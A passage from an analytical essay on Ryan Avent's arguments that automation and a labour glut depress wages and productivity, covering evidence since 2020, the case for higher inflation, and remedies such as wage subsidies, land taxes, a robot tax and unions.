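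It isn't clear that bad jobs multiplied in Britain either. Freund (2018), in *The Productivity Paradox*, separated productivity growth within sectors from the effect of workers moving between them. In America, moves towards less productive sectors had begun to hold growth back, as one would expect if Avent is right. In Britain, the drag from such moves had been shrinking since the 1990s, and another study that Freund cites found it had turned into a small boost by 2009. Most of Britain's productivity problem therefore arose within sectors. Deterred investment could still be the cause. The data also divide the economy into only ten sectors, so they would not show a shift towards worse jobs inside each one.

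Low wages can delay automation only for so long. Avent's interviewer at Social Europe mentioned Foxconn, which had reportedly replaced about 20,000 already low-paid Chinese workers with robots that paid for themselves within a year. Avent agreed that this was a race to the bottom that "humans are bound to lose". So by his account, the slow productivity growth is temporary.

### Robots, trade, weak demand or powerful employers

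The 900m workers in developing countries are a difficulty for Avent's argument, because they could have created a labour glut without any robots. He attributes their arrival partly to technology, since cheap communications let firms spread production across borders. But China's opening to foreign manufacturers began with a political decision in 1979. Many of the 900m also build houses or serve in shops for local customers, so they hardly compete with American workers.

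If trade were the main cause, pay should have suffered most in work that firms can move abroad, and the pressure should ease as Chinese wages rise. Machines would instead have hurt routine work wherever it was done, and the pressure would grow as they improved. Douglas Campbell, an economist whose response to Krugman appears in LAJ's *Robots and Inequality*, doubted both explanations. He and Lester Lusher had found that America's two largest trade shocks did not hit low-paid workers in exposed industries especially hard, and that industries which upgraded their equipment did not become more unequal.

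He also noted that Germany and Japan use many robots, but inequality had not risen there as it had in America. He attributed the difference to labour-market institutions and top tax rates, and blamed slow wage growth on a weak labour market and tight monetary policy. The comparison between countries is a strong argument against treating technology as the main cause of inequality. His comparison between industries is weaker evidence against Avent, because in Avent's account displaced workers leave their industry and push down pay elsewhere.

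Weak demand and powerful employers could each produce low pay and low investment too. In 2019 Avent accepted that either might explain why firms felt little pressure to automate, though he thought technology could lie behind both. Some evidence could still separate the three:

- If weak demand is the problem, a strong boom should use up the spare workers and raise pay at the bottom quickly. In Avent's account firms can call on more people and machines, so the rise should fade.
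- If employers are using their power to underpay, a higher minimum wage can raise pay without costing many jobs. Where labour is abundant and employers compete for it, a higher minimum should push them to automate or to hire fewer people. Hémous and colleagues cite American research that found job losses of this kind in occupations that machines can do.

### Evidence since 2020

America had something close to the required boom after the pandemic. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that pay rose so fast at the bottom that it reversed roughly a third of the increase in the gap between high and low earners since 1980. They attributed much of this to employers competing harder for workers, who were quitting more readily. This is evidence against a permanent glut of labour and for the explanations based on demand and employer power. But the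 pandemic also took people out of the workforce, which would raise pay on Avent's account too.

Productivity then grew a little faster, as he would expect when labour becomes more expensive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in output per hour at about 1.8% a year from late 2019 to mid-2025, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. The difference is small and has many possible causes.

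An unsigned Free exchange print column, *New research shows the robots are coming for jobs* (2021), reported research suggesting another reason automation and slow productivity growth might go together. Acemoglu, Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo used job data from 40,000 firms and found that those with more tasks suited to artificial intelligence hired less overall, especially from 2014 to 2018. They found no such effect across the whole economy. Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford University had argued in 2019 that the most valuable uses of AI, such as product recommendations, did not replace workers.

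Acemoglu also distinguished good automation from the "so-so" kind, which displaces workers but brings only small gains. If 15 people are needed to build and service the machine in the worked example, it saves only five workers on net, and output per worker rises only to about 10.5, even if those five stay idle. Acemoglu's example of so-so automation was the self-service checkout, and Avent had said that low-paid cashiers were delaying almost exactly this technology. If Acemoglu is right about checkouts, shops that kept their cashiers gave up very little productivity. But Avent's argument holds only if firms put off machines that would have raised productivity a lot.

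Avent's argument implies that if AI takes over more office work, would-be office workers will look for other jobs and push down pay there, even in jobs that no machine can do.

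## What he wanted central banks and governments to do

For years after the financial crisis, Avent's most urgent request was for more inflation. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, cut its benchmark interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. Avent argued repeatedly on the Free Exchange blog that the Fed could do more to revive spending.

### The case for higher inflation

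Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus the inflation they expect. A central bank can't push the stated rate far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. If the economy needs a very low real rate, expected inflation has to be high enough to produce it.

In a 2013 post, which the economist Scott Sumner quotes in The Money Illusion's *Ryan Avent on Secular Stagnation* (2015), Avent used an estimate by Robert Hall of Stanford University that the economy needed a real interest rate of −4%. With the stated rate at zero and expected inflation of 1.5%, the real rate was −1.5%, which was 2.5 points too high. Expected inflation of 4% would have lowered it enough. Avent saw a glut of savings, an ageing population and new technology as possible reasons the economy needed such a low rate, but he thought more inflation would get people back to work whatever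 the reason. He held central banks "entirely to blame" for not providing it.

In a 2012 speech, Jeremy Stein, a Fed governor, said there would have been an "open-and-shut case" for cutting the Fed's rate if it had been 3%. Avent saw a warning in this and, according to The Money Illusion's *Ryan Avent on Fed policy failure*, inferred that the Fed gave the economy less help once its rate reached zero. He wanted the Fed to reconsider its 2% inflation target, and thought the case for extra government spending in slumps might be stronger than economists had assumed.

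Hall instead reasoned that a sensible central bank would want a little more inflation and that the Fed was sensible, so it must be unable to produce it. Angry Bear's *The Upper Bound in the Fed's Head* quotes a post in which Avent asked why economists thought the Fed "helpless rather than just excessively cautious". In Macro Market Musings' *It's All But Official* (2014), David Beckworth, another economist, named Avent among those who believed that the Fed treated 2% as a ceiling. As evidence of caution, Beckworth pointed out that Fed officials consistently forecast inflation of no more than 2%, even two years ahead, when their own decisions would affect it. Officials who wanted to make up for years of low inflation would have forecast some overshoot.

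Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, preferred public investment to higher inflation because he feared that very cheap borrowing would fuel bubbles. Avent wanted both, with financial regulation to contain the bubbles. DeLong quoted Avent in Equitable Growth's *What Market Failures Underlie Our Fears of “Secular Stagnation”?* (2014), but warned that regulation to keep the wrong people out of risky investments also raises the return investors demand, which could undo the stimulus. He admitted that nobody had properly studied the size of this effect.

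By 2016 Avent had also endorsed a target for nominal GDP, which is a country's total income in money terms. Suppose a central bank aims for growth of 5% a year. If real output grows by 2%, the bank allows 3% inflation, but if machines help output to grow by 6%, prices can fall by 1%. In the Mercatus Center interview *Ryan Avent on The Wealth of Humans, Job Automation, and Globalization*, he said voters would accept a promise of higher incomes more easily than one of higher prices. He was less sure why central bankers resisted. That September he asked Sumner, in questions that appear in Econlib's *Ryan Avent asks* (2016), whether a new rule would overcome whatever was stopping central bankers from hitting their existing targets.

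Even with American unemployment down to 4.6%, Avent wanted inflation to run above 2% for a time, because interest rates could then rise and leave the Fed more room to cut them in the next recession. Sumner objected in The Money Illusion's *Better to undershoot a 3% target than overshoot a 2% target* (2017) that if inflation exceeds its target in booms, it has to fall short in slumps, when the economy most needs help. He preferred a 3% target. Sumner's arithmetic is correct if inflation must average 2%, but after years below that rate, an overshoot would only have brought the average closer to the target.

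The Fed adopted a mild version of this idea in August 2020, when it said it would let inflation run moderately above 2% after long periods below it. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, after pandemic shortages and heavy government spending, and the Fed dropped the policy in 2025. That peak was about seven points above the Fed's target, while Avent had asked for only a couple of extra points. The public's anger at higher prices suggests he was right about how hard it is to persuade people to accept more inflation.

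### Whether automation was a distraction

In 2011 Avent saw good monetary policy mainly as protection for workers while firms reorganised. He pointed out in *Technological unemployment* that the 1930s were a time of great innovation, but people gained little from it because the economy was so wretched.

By early 2014 Avent thought automation made the central bank's job much harder. In the R.A. post that Outside the Beltway quotes, he considers what happens when displaced workers compete for low-skilled jobs. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so if inflation is low, real wages can't fall far and some people find no work. If inflation is high, real wages fall and firms hire people for tasks that machines could do. More people then have jobs, but the economy produces less than it could. America after 2008 resembled the first case and Britain the second. His solution was for governments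 to reduce the supply of labour by shortening the full-time week, and to replace the lost pay with wage top-ups or a basic income.

Avent's argument that cheap labour delays automation weakens his case for higher inflation, which creates jobs partly by making labour cheaper. Higher inflation would help productivity only if it led to a boom strong enough to employ the spare workers and push real wages back up, as happened for low-paid Americans after the pandemic.

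In his 2017 essay, Avent added that low wages themselves weaken demand by moving income to people who save more of it. If $100 goes to a shareholder who spends $60, instead of to workers who would have spent $95, spending falls by $35. Since cheap labour also discourages investment, businesses don't invest the extra savings in machines.

Dean Baker, an economist at CEPR, thought that blaming automation excused policymakers. When the *New York Times* ran a debate on automation during the slowest productivity growth on record, he wrote that the real cause of unemployment and low pay was "bad economic policy", not technology. His objection is serious because a central bank can raise spending within a year or two, whereas retraining a workforce takes far longer, and officials who blame robots may tolerate unemployment they could reduce. American unemployment fell from 10% in 2009 to 3.5% in 2019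 while robots kept improving, so Baker's side was right about most of the joblessness.

There was little disagreement about the Fed. CEPR's *The Two Percent Inflation Trap* (2014) points out that the Fed could run inflation above 2% for several years without breaking its own rule, since its chairs had called 2% an average. Avent's 2013 argument even supports Baker's priorities. If a central bank can restore demand whatever has weakened it, it should do so even if technology is the cause.

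In 2019 Avent wrote that he now understood, as he had not when the book came out, why writers who thought weak demand was the most important problem dismissed automation so quickly. They had little time and space, small changes in policy could do a lot of good, and engaging with a doubtful idea might spread it. He conceded only that their choice of subject made sense, and still thought that people who worried about automation deserved "more than a haughty dismissal".

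### The remedies of 2014

Even a perfect central bank would leave many people in poorly paid jobs. In his special report for The Economist, Avent suggested that governments make less-skilled workers more productive, train more of them for skilled work, and support the incomes of those who still couldn't earn a living.

To raise productivity, Avent mostly wanted governments to remove obstacles. One was occupational licensing, which covered about 5% of American jobs in the 1950s and nearly a third in 2008, including work in nail salons. He also wanted cities to allow more housing. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, estimated that one new job in an innovative industry might create four or five service jobs nearby, but high rents reduce that number by taking money people would otherwise spend in restaurants and gyms. More housing fits Avent's diagnosis well, because it lets workers move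 to where their labour is worth more. Looser licensing is less clearly helpful, since newcomers to a trade also push down the pay of people already in it.

He called education the best hope for reducing the glut of less-skilled labour. Long-run studies of intensive pre-school programmes put their social return at 7–10% a year, and even replacing poor teachers with average ones noticeably raised a class's later earnings. Yet the same special report cites evidence that graduates already outnumbered suitable jobs. By 2016 Avent was more doubtful, telling the Mercatus Center interviewer that rich countries had already made their largest gains by sending almost everyone to school, and that few people could manage a graduate degree in engineering. The London School of Economics' notice for a talk about his book that September went further, listing education, wage subsidies and basic income as solutions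 that would "no longer work as they once did".

Avent preferred wage subsidies to large rises in the minimum wage as a way to support incomes. Suppose a worker costs $11 an hour and a machine that does the same job costs $12. A minimum wage of $13 would make the machine cheaper than the worker. A subsidy of $2 also gives the worker $13, but the firm still pays $11 and keeps the worker. As machines get cheaper, smaller rises in the minimum wage are enough to make firms replace workers. Avent accepted modest increases in the minimum wage, which some research suggested could raise productivity by reducing staff turnover. He called America's maximum subsidy for childless workers, $496 a year, miserly.

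Wage subsidies protect jobs by keeping labour cheap for firms, and Avent thought cheap labour was holding back productivity. They also draw more people into work, and when workers are plentiful, employers can offer lower pay. According to Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017), Cowen warned the same year that employers sometimes capture much of a subsidy's value.

A basic income would make labour more expensive, because it would raise the lowest wage people would accept. That suits Avent's diagnosis better, but in 2014 he treated it as an option to be used if the disruption became severe. He doubted that taxpayers would agree to support healthy adults who chose not to work. Swiss campaigners had just forced a referendum on the idea, and in 2016 voters rejected it by more than three to one. That year he favoured larger wage subsidies combined with a working week of about 30 hours. He knew this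 sounded like the lump-of-labour fallacy, but thought it justified during a transition that might last decades.

All this would cost money, and Avent feared that rich people would move or hide their income if governments taxed them much more. He wrote that the top 1% of earners paid 46% of all tax revenue in America and 28% in Britain. Those figures are far too high for all taxes and almost certainly refer to income tax alone, so governments depended less on the top 1% than he implied.

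His case for taxing land is stronger. Owners can't move land abroad, and a tax on its value doesn't reduce the supply. An owner who pays the same tax whether a city plot holds a car park or a block of flats has good reason to build the flats, if planners allow them. The tax would also recover some of the gains that Avent said were going to landowners in thriving cities.

### Gates's robot tax

In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a more direct source of revenue, a tax on robots. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, quotes his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. Gates thought a robot that took over the work should face a similar tax.

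The Economist answered him in an unsigned Free exchange print column. A passage in Memex's *Should robots be taxed* compares robots to blast furnaces or computers, capital investments of a kind that economists usually advise against taxing. Bruegel's summary gives two further arguments, both close to Avent's. Cheap labour might already give firms too little reason to automate. And if robots became abundant, their owners would be no better able than abundant workers to capture a share of the gains. A warehouse robot that any firm can rent will earn its owner little more than it costs, so a tax on its income might raise very little. On this reasoning, governments should tax whatever remains scarce, such as city land or the know-how of the most successful companies.

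Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, objected that nobody could say which machines to tax. Boarding-pass kiosks replace workers, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine. He also imagined 50 people who could build robots to do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them, and society would lose the extra output. He thought it better to allow the robots and share the proceeds. The Economist also doubted that the robots' owners would end up with much of the wealth the robots created.

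Summers compared robots to foreign trade, which economists also recommend on the grounds that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. But this comparison shows the weakness in his argument, because governments often fail to compensate the losers. In 2019 Avent recalled that, until recently, almost all economists had dismissed the idea that trade could do workers lasting harm. The robot tax is still a poor way to help them, but opposing it doesn't make redistribution more likely.

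### Unions

Redistribution depends on political power, which may help explain why Avent changed his mind about unions. In a 2019 newsletter he wrote that he had been reluctant to turn to organised labour in his book, and called that reluctance "intellectual baggage" he had since discarded. He also argued that industrial workers had shared in growth only after a long and violent struggle for the right to organise, and after governments began to provide schooling, regulation and a safety net.

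A union that wins higher pay makes labour more expensive, which should speed up automation. In Avent's account, that is good for productivity but hard on anyone who loses a job. Unlike a minimum wage, a union can also bargain over how a firm introduces its machines. In his 2017 essay, Avent listed training and profit-sharing among the things workers had become too weak to demand.

But the labour glut that makes unions desirable in his account also weakens them, because a strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers with other workers or machines. Unions also bargain mainly for their own members. A lorry drivers' union might win retraining and a share of the profits before driverless lorries arrive, but it could do little for office cleaners whose pay falls when former drivers apply for cleaning jobs.
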